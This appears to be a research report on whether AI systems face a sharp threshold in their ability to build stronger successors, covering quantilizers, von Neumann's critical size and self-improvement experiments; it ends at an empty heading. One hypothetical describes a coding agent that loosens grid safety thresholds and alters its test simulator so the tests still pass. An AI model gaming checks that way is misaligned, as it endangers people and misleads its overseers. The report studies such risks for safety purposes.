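# Whether there is a sharp competence threshold for AI systems building stronger successors

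## Mild optimizers and the protection that inability gives

A *successor* is an AI system that another AI system builds or helps to build, including a new version of the builder. AI safety researchers disagree about whether the ability to build stronger successors will arrive suddenly, at some critical level of competence, or gradually, as AI takes over more of AI research. The answer matters most for proposed designs that pursue their goals only mildly. Such a system may act safely itself, but nothing guarantees that its successor would be mild too. The lack of a guarantee does no harm as long as the mild system cannot build a stronger one.

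### Maximizers

A *maximizer* is a system that picks whatever action scores highest on its objective. In the usual formal definition, the score is expected utility, which is the average value the objective gives to the action's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the action is to produce each one. This causes trouble because written objectives leave things out. *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, gives the example of a maximizer that tries to win money on the stock market with no regard for whether it crashes the market.

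*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) puts this worry in mathematical form. It assumes that training makes an agent's values agree with human values on all but a small fraction of the possible states of the world, and that the agent then optimizes without limit. If humans regard no state as perfect, an agent that disagrees with them about a single state can be catastrophic. The paper gives the example of a railway with two switches, which have four possible settings between them. The agent agrees with its designers about three settings but gives its highest rating to the fourth, in which two trains collide. Choosing a setting at random causes the collision one time in four, while maximizing causes it every time. The theorem shows only that such agents exist, and the paper does not give a probability that training would produce one.

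Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a stronger conclusion from stronger assumptions (chiefly that learning the value of one kind of outcome reveals nothing about the value of another). Under these assumptions, nearly any fixed objective that scores outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Random or simple behavior is safe under the same assumptions. The paper's example is a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulation tests. A very capable agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent that acts at random would struggle to get even one code change accepted.

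Marklund and colleagues also make a formal case for mild optimization. They prove that an agent with a poor objective can still do better than a safe starting point if the right amount of constraint keeps its behavior close to that starting point.

### Mild optimizers and the quantilizer

A *mild optimizer* is a system designed to achieve a goal well enough without pushing its objective as high as it can. The reference page *Mild optimization* on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this literature, gives the example of a system that is asked to paint one car pink, paints one and stops.

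A modest objective does not produce this behavior by itself. Suppose the score is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A plan with a 0.9999 chance of success still beats a plan with a 0.999 chance, so a maximizer could keep spending resources to raise the probability further. A *satisficer* accepts any plan whose expected utility clears a threshold, say 0.95, so it may well stop early. But a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also clears the threshold, however extreme its methods, and the rule gives no reason to prefer a gentler plan.

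Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the *quantilizer* in 2016 as a more exact kind of mildness. It starts from a *base distribution*, written γ: the spread of ordinary actions, such as those that human workers would take in the same position, each with its probability. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks among them at random in proportion to their base probabilities. With a thousand equally likely plans and q = 0.01, it keeps the best ten and draws one by lot. In symbols, the probability Q(a) that it takes action a is

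Q(a) = γ(a)/q if a is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise,

with a small correction for an action that straddles the cut. Setting q = 1 gives plain imitation of the base distribution. As q shrinks toward zero the quantilizer turns into a maximizer over whatever actions the base distribution contains.

The guarantee follows almost at once. Throwing away the lower-ranked actions leaves a share q of the original probability, and scaling that share back up to 1 multiplies each surviving action by 1/q. So for every action

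Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, and an action that the base distribution never produces stays at zero. The same limit holds for any set of actions, because their probabilities add. Expected damage, the sum of each action's damage weighted by its probability, is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, or ten times for q = 0.1 and a hundred times for q = 0.01. This holds even if the designers don't know which actions are damaging. MIRI reports that Taylor also proved that no other strategy with this protection achieves a higher expected utility.

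Experimental support is thin. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on a simulated car between two hills, a simulated hopping robot and a pinball video game, each with a flawed reward that an agent could exploit. In all three, agents that maximized the flawed reward did badly on the real aim, and quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation of human players on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. Most of the safety in these tests seems to have come from the human demonstrations.

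Carey also showed that the guarantee about overall performance fails if ordinary actions can carry unlimited benefits that the objective omits, since selection may discard those benefits and keep the hidden harms. The limit on probabilities holds even then, and the argument about successors uses only that limit. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design, which seems fair. It is useful here because it gives a way to quantify restraint.

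### What a mild system may build

Mildness describes how a system chooses, so what it builds need not be mild. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) makes this point about satisficers. A maximizer's expected result on a given goal is at least as good as a satisficer's, because a maximizer never settles for the lesser of two options. Turning itself into a maximizer is therefore an easy way for a satisficer to meet its threshold.

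A commenter on the post, BruceyB, gave the example of a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips that enters a game show. The show opens with a coin toss. If the satisficer loses the toss, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, the host offers 9, and refusing the 9 brings 10. A satisficer would accept the 9 because that meets its target, so its expectation is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below the target. A maximizer would hold out for the 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so the satisficer can reach its target in expectation only if it stops being a satisficer before the coin lands.

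Another reader objected that the result depends on how Armstrong defines a satisficer. If the objective itself levels off, so that paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing, the satisficer has no reason to become a maximizer. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer with a bounded objective, and the pink car example shows how far it might go. By the end, they disagreed more about words than about behavior. A different commenter pointed out that the satisficer need not change itself, which matters more for successors. An easy way to satisfice is often to build a maximizing helper that gathers resources, and the helper may carry on after the satisficer has what it needs. LessWrong describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because building another satisficer and building a maximizer both count as good enough.

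This loophole is narrower for a quantilizer, because its plans must both score well and occur reasonably often in the base distribution. If handing the work to a maximizer is very unusual among ordinary actions, a quantilizer will seldom do it, even when it has the highest expected utility. It could still happen, and the selection step makes it more likely, because plans that create a powerful optimizer tend to score well.

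Let p be the probability that an action from the base distribution creates a dangerous successor. The guarantee limits the quantilizer's probability of creating one to p/q. If p is one in a million and q is 0.01, that limit is one in ten thousand. The quantilizer reaches the limit if every plan that creates a dangerous successor lands in the top 1%, which is plausible. The protection runs out quickly as p grows. With the same q, the limit is one in a hundred when p is one in ten thousand. When p is 0.01, the guarantee gives no protection, because the whole top 1% could consist of plans that create dangerous successors.

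These figures are for one decision. A quantilizer whose risk per decision is at the one-in-ten-thousand limit has about a 63% chance of creating a dangerous successor at least once in ten thousand independent decisions.

The guarantee weakens much further when a plan unfolds in steps. Suppose a dangerous successor requires three particular code changes, each of which an ordinary worker would make, independently, one time in a hundred. Under the base distribution, all three occur together one time in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses the three changes as a single plan produces the combination with probability at most one in ten thousand. If it chooses each change separately, it can raise the probability of each from 1% to 100%, so it could build the successor every time. Over n separate choices, the factor 1/q becomes (1/q)^n. This is one reason MIRI warns that ordinary quantilizers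 behave poorly in repeated games. Designers can keep the total factor at 1/q by using the nth root of q at each step, but for a hundred steps and q = 0.01 that root is about 0.955. The system would then discard only the worst 4.5% of its options at each step and would be close to an imitator.

### Stability and what it assumes

A standard objection to agents that randomize is that they sometimes take actions their own objective ranks below the best, so they stand to gain by rewriting themselves to always take the best one. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, a technical post on the same forum, answers that this holds only for an agent that trusts its objective completely. Suppose the agent assumes only that its objective differs from the true one by at most a small amount ε on average over the base distribution. The error could then be concentrated on any single action that its objective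 ranks highly. Randomizing over the top fraction of actions is therefore the best policy against the worst case, and the agent has no incentive to become a maximizer.

The same assumption supports an argument about successors. Consider a quantilizer that chooses its whole policy once, at the start. A policy that builds a harmful maximizer scores well on U and terribly on V. Suppose the two scores differ by at least G for every such policy, and let p be the total probability of these policies under the base distribution. They contribute at least pG to the average difference, which cannot exceed ε, so p is at most ε/G. The quantilizer then follows one of these policies with probability at most ε/(Gq), which is tiny if the harm is large enough. In this sense, a quantilizer is stable whenever its base distribution is safe.

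The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that p is small, meaning that actions drawn from the base distribution almost never create dangerous successors. The argument gives no way to check whether a given distribution meets this assumption. Testing it by trial is unattractive because the actions would have to be carried out in the world, where one could create a dangerous successor. Seeing no dangerous successor in N independent draws supports a p below roughly 3/N at 95% confidence, so confirming that p is below one in a million would take about three million draws. The selection rule itself also doesn't favor mild successors. If the base distribution produces maximizers as often as quantilizers when it produces an agent at all, nothing in the rule favors building another quantilizer over a maximizer.

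### Why p might be small

A base distribution of human conduct includes almost no literal self-modification, because people have no source code to rewrite. It does include building AI systems, which many people do for a living. The main reason p is low is that a person or system acting alone would fail.

We can split p into the chance that an ordinary action is an attempt to build a stronger system and the chance that an attempt succeeds. If one action in a hundred is an attempt, one attempt in ten thousand succeeds, and every success is dangerous, then p is one in a million, as before. If one attempt in ten succeeds instead, p rises to one in a thousand, and the limit for a quantilizer with q = 0.01 rises from one in ten thousand to one in ten, even though its goal, its value of q and its preference for ordinary actions have not changed.

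In this report, *inability* means that a mild system cannot yet build a successor stronger than itself, and *successor-building competence* means how capable a successor a system can produce with given resources. In the example, p is close to zero because of inability. Marklund and colleagues' clumsy coding agent has the same protection, since an agent that cannot get a code change accepted cannot build a better agent.

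The protection also limits how much useful work the system can do. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers the most natural source of a base distribution, a language model that imitates what people write, and prompts it for the plan of a good person. One sample from such a model is very unlikely to take over the world, but it is also very unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry, because people rarely do either. Asking for the plan of an extremely capable person raises the chance of both, and so does lowering q. The post also argues that developers who want more capability would probably do better to train a larger model for longer than to quantilize, since setting q = 0.01 means drawing and scoring about a hundred samples for each action. But a larger model changes the base distribution by adding more competent actions, including more competent attempts to build AI.

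So the commercial route to making a mild system more useful also raises p, and a figure of one in a million applies to a system at one level of competence. It is an open question how the success rate of attempts changes as a system gets better at building successors. The rate might stay near zero up to some critical level and then jump, or it might rise a little with every gain in competence.

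## When a system can build something as good as itself

### The successor function

Whether the success rate jumps or rises gradually depends on how a new system's capability varies with its builder's. Let c be a system's capability on some numerical scale. The *successor function* S(c) is the capability of the best successor that the system can build without human researchers contributing ideas, code or decisions. The *break-even threshold* is the value of c at which S(c) = c, so the best successor a system can build is exactly as capable as itself.

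Under the invented rule S(c) = c²/10, the break-even capability is 10. A system of capability 8 can build a successor of capability 6.4, which can build one of 4.1, which can build one of 1.7. A system of capability 12 can build one of 14.4, which can build one of 20.7, which can build one of 43. The two systems start fairly close together, but after three generations their descendants' capabilities differ by a factor of more than 25.

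An exact copy doesn't count as a successor here, because an AI system is a set of files and copying files takes no skill. If copies counted, every system could build something as good as itself. Copying still matters in practice, because a builder whose new system is worse can keep using the old one. So below the threshold, a real line of systems would probably stall rather than shrink like the line in the example.

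S also depends on the computers, data and published research available to the builder. If doubling the computing power doubled the capability of the successor a system could build, the rule would become c²/5 and the threshold would fall from 10 to 5. The system of capability 8 could then build a successor of capability 12.8 without having improved itself.

### Von Neumann's critical size

The idea of such a threshold goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who proposed it in a talk in September 1948 and developed it in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966) contrasts two common observations. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another seems to need a full description of it plus rules for assembly, which suggests that a product should be simpler than its builder.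 But living things have offspring as complex as themselves, and their descendants have become more complex over the course of evolution.

He answered that both observations are right, on different sides of a "critical size below which the process of synthesis is degenerative". Above that size, machines can build machines more complex than themselves, and the process can become explosive. By complexity, or "complication", he meant how involved a thing's operations are rather than its structure, which brings the idea close to capability. The exact wording may not be his, because the lectures survive only through a poor transcript that Arthur Burks edited heavily after von Neumann's death.

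Von Neumann showed that a machine can reproduce without being more complex than its offspring. His design has three units: A builds any machine X from loose parts when given a description of X, B copies descriptions, and C controls the other two. C has B make two copies of the description, then has A build X, which uses up one copy, and attaches the other copy to X. If the description is of A, B and C themselves, the result is a second complete machine with its own description, ready to repeat the process. This avoids an infinite regress because the machine uses the description in two ways, once as instructions and once as a string to copy without reading. The design can also include a fourth unit, D, that does some other job. A random change in the part of the description that covers D passes to later generations, so a line of machines can vary and perhaps improve.

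The critical size was a conjecture. A working design proves that some machine can avoid degeneration, but not that every smaller machine degenerates. Von Neumann guessed that the minimum number of parts was in the millions, and admitted he had no good estimate and no way yet to measure complication. In a later manuscript in the same volume, he said he could prove that such constructions exist, but not that they are the best possible. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, puts the one design he developed in detail at about 200,000 grid cells, including its description. That size sets an upper limit on the minimum for machines of that kind, but it doesn't set a lower limit.

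Von Neumann wanted to explain more than copying, since crystals also reproduce in a sense. Rocha (2025), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, reads his lectures as a search for the minimum complexity that permits evolution by natural selection. This limits what we can learn from them about AI, because von Neumann's machine can build anything that someone describes to it but can't design anything. Better descriptions arise only by random mutation, and he expected most mutations to be lethal.

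The same gap exists for AI systems. A system that can rerun the published recipe for its own training can build something as good as itself, much as von Neumann's machine can. To build something better, it needs a recipe that nobody has written yet, and writing one may take considerably more ability.

### Generation rank

Menezes and Kabamba (2008), in *On the Seeding of Self-Reproducing Systems*, report that nobody published a value for von Neumann's threshold in the following sixty years. They were interested in robot colonies on other planets. Launching a few machines that can multiply would be cheaper than launching the whole colony. Their report summarizes a theory that makes the threshold exact.

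The theory starts with a set of machines M, a set of resources R and a rule G. When machine x works on resource r, the outcome is y = G(x, r), which may or may not be another machine. Let M₀ be the set of all machines, M₁ the set of machines that can produce a member of M₀, M₂ the set of those that can produce a member of M₁, and so on. Each set lies inside the one before. If the number of machines is finite, the sets stop shrinking at some number ρ. A machine's *generation rank* is the number of the last set that contains it, unless it never drops out, in which case it has full rank, ρ.

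Suppose a factory can build a lathe, the lathe can build a hammer, and the hammer can build nothing, while a bacterium can produce another bacterium. The hammer has rank 0, the lathe 1 and the factory 2. Only the bacterium belongs to M₃ and every later set, so ρ is 3 and the bacterium has full rank.

Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy (2011), in *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems*, prove that a machine can produce offspring of no lower rank than its own if and only if it has full rank. Below this threshold, every generation has lower rank than the one before, because a machine's rank is then the length of the longest line of descendants it can start, and its child's line must be at least one generation shorter.

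Their application is a simulated robot arm that assembles another arm from components. Small placement errors grow from one generation to the next until an arm is too inaccurate to build a working copy. Adding a single ability, sensing and correcting its errors, lets the arm keep reproducing, which is a clear case of a sharp threshold in an engineered system.

But rank measures only how long a line can last, not what else the machines can do. A bacterium has full rank but doesn't get any smarter. Under the rule S(c) = c²/10, the line that starts 8, 6.4, 4.1, 1.7 never reaches zero. If any capability above zero qualifies a system as a machine, that line doesn't count as degenerating under the theory, although each member is weaker than its parent. The threshold at 10 appears only if someone sets a higher minimum. With a minimum of 5, the system of capability 8 has rank 1, because its successor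 of 6.4 can build nothing that qualifies, and only systems at 10 or above can continue the line forever. So the theorem is about reproduction, and any conclusion about intelligence has to come from the choice of minimum.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, try to apply von Neumann's threshold to AI more directly. They conjecture that a system can keep improving itself without human help only if it can simulate its own operation well enough to find and correct its faults. They use a standard theorem about computation to prove that programs able to simulate their own code exist. The proof doesn't show that AI systems need this ability, and one reason to doubt that they do is that human researchers build AI systems without being able to simulate their own brains. A system that trains a separate successor may likewise need to understand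 the successor better than it understands itself.

### The proportionality thesis

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than humans at designing machines would design still better ones, and so on. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, identified the assumption on which this argument most depends and called it the *proportionality thesis*: a gain in intelligence always yields a proportional gain in the intelligence of the systems one can design. His formal version uses what is in effect the successor function and requires the gain to be at least proportional. For any two capabilities c₁ < c₂,

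S(c₂)/S(c₁) ≥ c₂/c₁.

This is the same as requiring that the ratio S(c)/c never falls as c rises. Under this condition, if humans can build a system 10% more capable than themselves, every later system can build a successor at least 10% more capable than itself, and capability passes a hundred times the human level within 49 generations.

The thesis implies that a line of systems that has risen above break-even will not fall back to it, but it does not imply that there is a threshold. If S(c) is exactly proportional to c, there is no threshold, because every system can build a better one, however weak it is, when S(c) is 1.2c, and no system can when S(c) is 0.8c.

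Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. A 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every generation would be better than the last, but the total gain would never exceed about 21%. He found this less plausible than proportional gains because small differences between people can have large effects: Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person designs nothing of comparable importance. That comparison is rather weak evidence, because it shows how much designers differ at one moment, when they all face the same problems, and the worry is that the remaining problems get harder.

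The philosopher David Thorstad bases an objection on the history of hardware, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, but nobody would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. On problems such as chess, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in hardware has brought only linear gains in performance. This is good evidence of diminishing returns to hardware. It bears only indirectly on Chalmers's thesis, which concerns returns to better designers, because better designers might get more out of the same hardware.

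Both arguments also depend on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers pointed out that if the thesis holds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. If successive systems score 10, 12 and 14.4, each scores 20% higher than the last, but on a logarithmic scale the scores rise by equal amounts, so each increase is a smaller proportion of the total. Break-even doesn't depend on the scale in this way, because a successor that is as capable as its builder on one scale is as capable on every scale that ranks systems in the same order.

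AI systems are hard to rank, since a successor could write better code than its builder but plan worse experiments. Chalmers suggested replacing intelligence with a narrower capacity that helps build systems with more of it, such as programming ability, and then asking which other abilities rise with it. For questions about successors, the natural capacity to use as c is competence at building successors, because a line of systems that got better at chess but worse at building AI would soon end.

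### How many crossings

A break-even point is a value of c where S(c) = c, and the shape of the curve S(c) determines how many there are. The table shows two systems over two generations under six invented rules, leaving out the trivial case c = 0.

| Rule for S(c) | Where S(c) = c | Line starting at 8 | Line starting at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c²/10 | 10 | 6.4, 4.1 | 14.4, 20.7 |
| 10(c/10)^1.1 | 10 | 7.8, 7.6 | 12.2, 12.5 |
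| √(10c) | 10 | 8.9, 9.5 | 11.0, 10.5 |
| c²/10, but never above 18 | 10 and 18 | 6.4, 4.1 | 14.4, 18 |
| 1.2c | nowhere | 9.6, 11.5 | 14.4, 17.3 |
| 0.8c | nowhere | 6.4, 5.1 | 9.6, 7.7 |

The square-root rule breaks even at 10, but 10 is a ceiling because the curve crosses the break-even line from above. Even very weak systems can build better ones, and the gains shrink toward zero as they approach 10. A mild system with this successor function is therefore not protected by an inability to build something stronger until it reaches the ceiling. A crossing acts as a threshold in von Neumann's sense only if the curve goes from below the line to above it.

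The rule with a limit of 18 has a threshold at 10 and a ceiling at 18, and a new method of building AI could raise the ceiling or add another threshold beyond it. S(c) could also equal c over a range of capabilities. If a system of capability 10 can repeat the process that built it, but only a system of capability 15 can invent a better process, every system between 10 and 15 builds a successor only as good as itself.

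The first two rules both have a threshold at 10, but one is much steeper. Real attempts vary in quality, so suppose results scatter around S(c) with a standard deviation of 1. Under the steeper rule, c²/10, a system of capability 8 has about a 5% chance of building something better than itself, and a system of capability 12 has about a 99% chance. Under the shallower rule, the chances are 43% and 59%. The threshold is *sharp in capability* only under the steeper rule. Under the shallower one, a system well below the threshold can still succeed often, which would leave a quantilizer with very little protection.

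### Four claims about AI that builds AI

Break-even is one of four claims that are easy to confuse. The weakest is that AI speeds up AI progress at all. A program that finds bugs can make this true even if it has no chance of building anything like itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between research assistance, which AI systems have demonstrated, and reliable, sustained improvement with little human direction.

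The claim that AI breaks even concerns only what a system can do unaided, while the claim that progress sustains itself covers the whole research process, including the people involved. Progress sustains itself once each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of the same size, which is called the *criticality threshold*. The comparison with a nuclear critical mass, made by Turing and later by Eliezer Yudkowsky, applies to this second claim.

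Either of these can be true without the other. In Chalmers's series of 10%, 5% and 2.5%, every system builds a better one, so AI has passed break-even, but each improvement is half the size of the last and progress fades. Conversely, research by people and AI systems together can be self-sustaining even if the systems would build only worse successors without the people. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models research as this kind of joint work. In the model, progress becomes self-amplifying when gains in AI capability speed up later research by more than the growing difficulty of research slows it down. No particular level of capability guarantees this, and laboratories that learn from one another can reach self-amplifying progress together even when none of them would reach it alone.

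An AI system could become able to build something as good as itself long before AI replaces all human researchers, because people may still contribute enough to be worth employing even when the system could manage without them. Even full replacement would not guarantee self-sustaining progress, since the remaining problems could become harder faster than the AI researchers improve.

A mild system becomes able to build a stronger successor at break-even, the point where it can build something as good as itself, or a little above that point if matching itself is easier than surpassing itself. Evidence that AI speeds up research, or that some people still work in AI laboratories, doesn't show whether a system has got that far.

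### Sharp in capability and sharp in calendar time

A threshold can be sharp in capability without being *sharp in calendar time*, which would require the world to cross it within a short period. Under the steep rule c²/10, a system that starts just above the threshold at 10.1 has successors at 10.2, 10.4, 10.8, 11.7, 13.7, 18.9 and 35.7. Suppose the *generation time*, from one system to the successor it helped to build, is a year. Capability then rises by 16% in the first four years and triples in the next three. With a generation time of one month, the same rise takes seven months.

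A gradual rise can also look like a sharp threshold to an observer who sees only the dates. Under the shallow rule, the chance of success rises only from 43% to 59% between capabilities 8 and 12. But if human researchers with more computing power take AI from 8 to 12 in half a year, the whole rise happens in that time.

The speed of progress is therefore a poor guide to whether AI has crossed either kind of threshold. Burtsev shows that progress can become self-amplifying before anyone can see it accelerate, because the extra growth is small at first and arrives only when a successor is ready. A larger budget can also make progress fast even when the feedback is too weak to sustain that pace.

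## Experiments in which AI systems try to improve AI systems

To measure directly how capable a successor an AI system can build, researchers would have to give it a fixed budget, let it build a new system alone, and compare the two. Training a leading model costs too much for them to do this routinely, so they run smaller tests in which a language model rewrites the program that controls it, turns its own answers into training data, or trains a much smaller model.

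### A program that rewrites itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. They started with a *scaffold*, ordinary code that controls what a language model is asked and what happens to its answers. Their scaffold, the improver, takes any program and a way of scoring it, asks the model for better versions and returns the one that scores highest. The improver is itself a program, so they ran it on its own code. They scored each improver by the average quality of the programs it produced for a test task, and the highest-scoring one rewrote its own code in the next round.

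The test task was to predict labels for strings of ten bits. A string's label depended on whether a hidden subset of its bits held an odd or even number of ones, and a few of the labels were wrong. Average accuracy on fresh examples rose over one to three rounds of rewriting with GPT-4, but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. GPT-3.5's first improver reached 65%, compared with 61% for GPT-4's, because GPT-4's more elaborate solutions often ran out of time.

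The contrast between the models is real but rough. The GPT-4 average covers only five runs, and performance in a single run could fall as well as rise. Three of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs still gained at least 3%. Three models are also too few to show whether the change from failure to success is abrupt.

GPT-3.5's failures are more informative than the averages. Its ideas were mostly sensible, but its code was often too simple or incorrect. Some of its edits replaced random text in a program, which did less damage to a short solution than to the longer improver. The damaged improver then had to write the next one, a process much like the degeneration von Neumann described in machines below a critical size. In other runs, the process selected an improver that returned its input unchanged, so progress stopped.

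An improver that had used GPT-4 to rewrite itself for four rounds on the bit-string task also beat the original on five new tasks without further changes. Its score on one kind of logic puzzle rose from 21% to 75%, but on a scheduling-like assignment problem only from 20.6% to 22.1%. GPT-4 itself did not change, so all of these gains came from using it better.

### Generating answers and judging them

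STOP relied on an outside score, but without one, a model has to judge its own work. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies a common loop in which a model writes many answers to each question, grades them, and trains on the ones it graded well. It defines the *generation-verification gap* as the average score of the answers the model keeps minus the average score of all its answers. If training works, the gap is roughly how much the model's average score rises in one round.

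A little arithmetic shows why judgment matters so much. Let a be the share of a model's answers that are right. Suppose it accepts a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. The share of right answers among those it accepts is

at / (at + (1 − a)f).

If a model answers correctly 40% of the time and accepts 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, 57% of the answers in its training data will be right, a gain of 17 percentage points. If it accepts 80% of both, the data will still be 40% right, and the model will train on a smaller sample of what it already produces. If it accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, the data will be less than 40% right.

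The loop can also do harm when the model's judgment adds nothing. *Model collapse* is the loss or distortion that builds up when each generation of a model trains on the output of the last. Suppose a model gives a certain unusual answer 1% of the time. A sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of missing it, and a successor trained only on a sample that misses it is unlikely to give it. Over many generations, this removes most rare answers, including correct ones. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) adds that producing more samples does not determine what would make a successor better. A reliable check can prevent collapse because it adds information about which samples to keep.

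Larger models generally judge better. On grade-school mathematics problems, Song and colleagues found no positive gap for their smallest models under nearly all methods of checking, even though those models got some of the problems right. Among larger models, they measured the relative gap, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement. When the models wrote out their reasoning before giving a score, the relative gap rose steadily with training compute, roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. So there seems to be a minimum size for a positive gap, above which the relative gap rises gradually. That minimum is not clear-cut, because a later comparison in the same paper reports a gain of 3.4 points for the smallest Qwen-2 model, one of those below the minimum, under one simple method of checking.

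Sudoku gave a much sharper result. The puzzles were four-by-four, and checking a solution should be easier than finding one. For Qwen-2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), filtering their own answers changed the score by no more than a tenth of a point. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of puzzles, and filtering raised that by 17 points. This looks like a threshold, but the test included no Qwen-2 model between 7 and 72 billion parameters, so the transition could be fairly wide. On trivia questions, where checking can't supply a fact the model lacks, no size of model gained as much as one point, although the largest answered 41% correctly.

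The crossing point therefore depends on the checker as well as the task. The gap grew when a stronger model checked the same writer's answers, and shrank when a stronger model wrote answers for the same checker, because the stronger writer's mistakes were harder to spot. The second result counts against endless self-improvement, since a model that gets better at answering also makes its own answers harder to judge.

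Models above the floor did not keep improving. When four Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters repeated the loop on the mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and it did not last noticeably longer in the larger models. Part of the smaller models' first-round gain came from learning to give answers in the required format. Later rounds made the models more likely to produce a correct answer within a few attempts but less likely to produce one within many attempts, so their answers had lost some of the variety that the loop depends on.

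Researchers have mostly built self-improvement loops in fields where results can be checked. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRSI / RSI2*, found that 69% of 45 recent self-improving systems work toward a target that a machine can check, such as a software test or an answer key. In their wider count of 55 working loops across 22 fields, 53 are in fields where work can be checked by tests, simulation or reproducing a known result. Ease of checking predicted how many loops a field had, even after they controlled for how much models know about the field. The link between models' knowledge and the number of loops was weaker and no longer statistically significant once they controlled for ease of checking. Economics and history, for example, have no loops, though models do fairly well on exam questions in both. The count partly reflects which loops took little money or effort to try, so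 it can't show that loops in such fields are impossible.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

An *agent* is a language model with a scaffold that lets it take actions, such as running programs and editing files. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies STOP's idea to a whole coding agent. The agent reads the logs of its failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. An archive keeps every version that can still edit code, and any of them may later become the parent of a new version. The search can therefore return to a version that looked poor at first.

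Over 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing faults in real software, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A version in which the original agent did all the rewriting improved early and then quickly levelled off, which is good evidence that the better coding agents were also better at improving agents. Break-even requires this kind of feedback, although here it operated only on the scaffold.

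Many of the changes got more out of the same model. The agent learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to make several attempts, and to have a model choose the best one. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the improved scaffold scored 59.5%, compared with 19% for the original scaffold. So the new code also helped a model that hadn't written it, and switching models added almost ten points to the score the whole search had reached. The researchers regard the fixed model as a limit, and they left open whether a longer run would have kept improving. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

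*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, 2026) argues that an agent with a fixed model will eventually reach a ceiling, though rewriting its scaffold can let it solve more problems first. Adding more agents doesn't remove the ceiling if they all fail on the same problems. In a test of 30 agents from one model family, a majority failed on each of 23 of the 55 tasks, and there was at least one task that none of them solved. On a public coding benchmark, the gain from each extra round of revision also shrank toward zero, but the tasks left by then were fewer and harder. Bobadilla-Suarez proposes an experiment to test the argument about scaffolds but has not run it.

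Another difficulty is that skill at a task may be a poor guide to skill at building better agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. That measure is closer to competence at building successors than a coding score is.

The most careful recent test is AIDE², described in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It rewrites agents that do AI research tasks, such as training models and designing algorithms. Every candidate gets the same budget and is graded on data it never sees. In one eight-day run, seven of 99 proposed rewrites were accepted as improvements. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that Weco AI had developed over two years. The final agent also matched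 or beat Weco AI's agent on four benchmarks that had played no part in the run, including one on weather forecasting.

These gains look real, but the number of accepted proposals, seven in the main run, is weak evidence of whether earlier gains made later ones easier. If the scores of the starting agent and all 99 proposals had been random draws from the same distribution, about four proposals would have set a new record on average. AIDE² accepted seven, two and four proposals in its three complete runs. In the main run, the accepted proposals came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, with no sign of speeding up.

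The company's human-built agent, running on a stronger model than the candidates used, wrote all the rewrites in the main run. The run therefore tested whether a good agent can improve another agent, and only indirectly whether the improved agent can do the same. The more direct test of self-sustaining improvement came when the researchers put a discovered agent in the rewriting role. It kept producing accepted improvements, but the results were too noisy, and further runs too expensive, to show whether it was any better at the job than the human-built agent.

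*The Trinity* (2026) reports a similar slowing for agents that work with images as well as text. With the underlying model fixed, their average score on unseen benchmarks rose from 42.1 to 64.1 over four rounds. The paper stresses that improvement continued after the first success, but the first round added 15.6 points and the next three added only 6.4 combined.

### Agents that train other models

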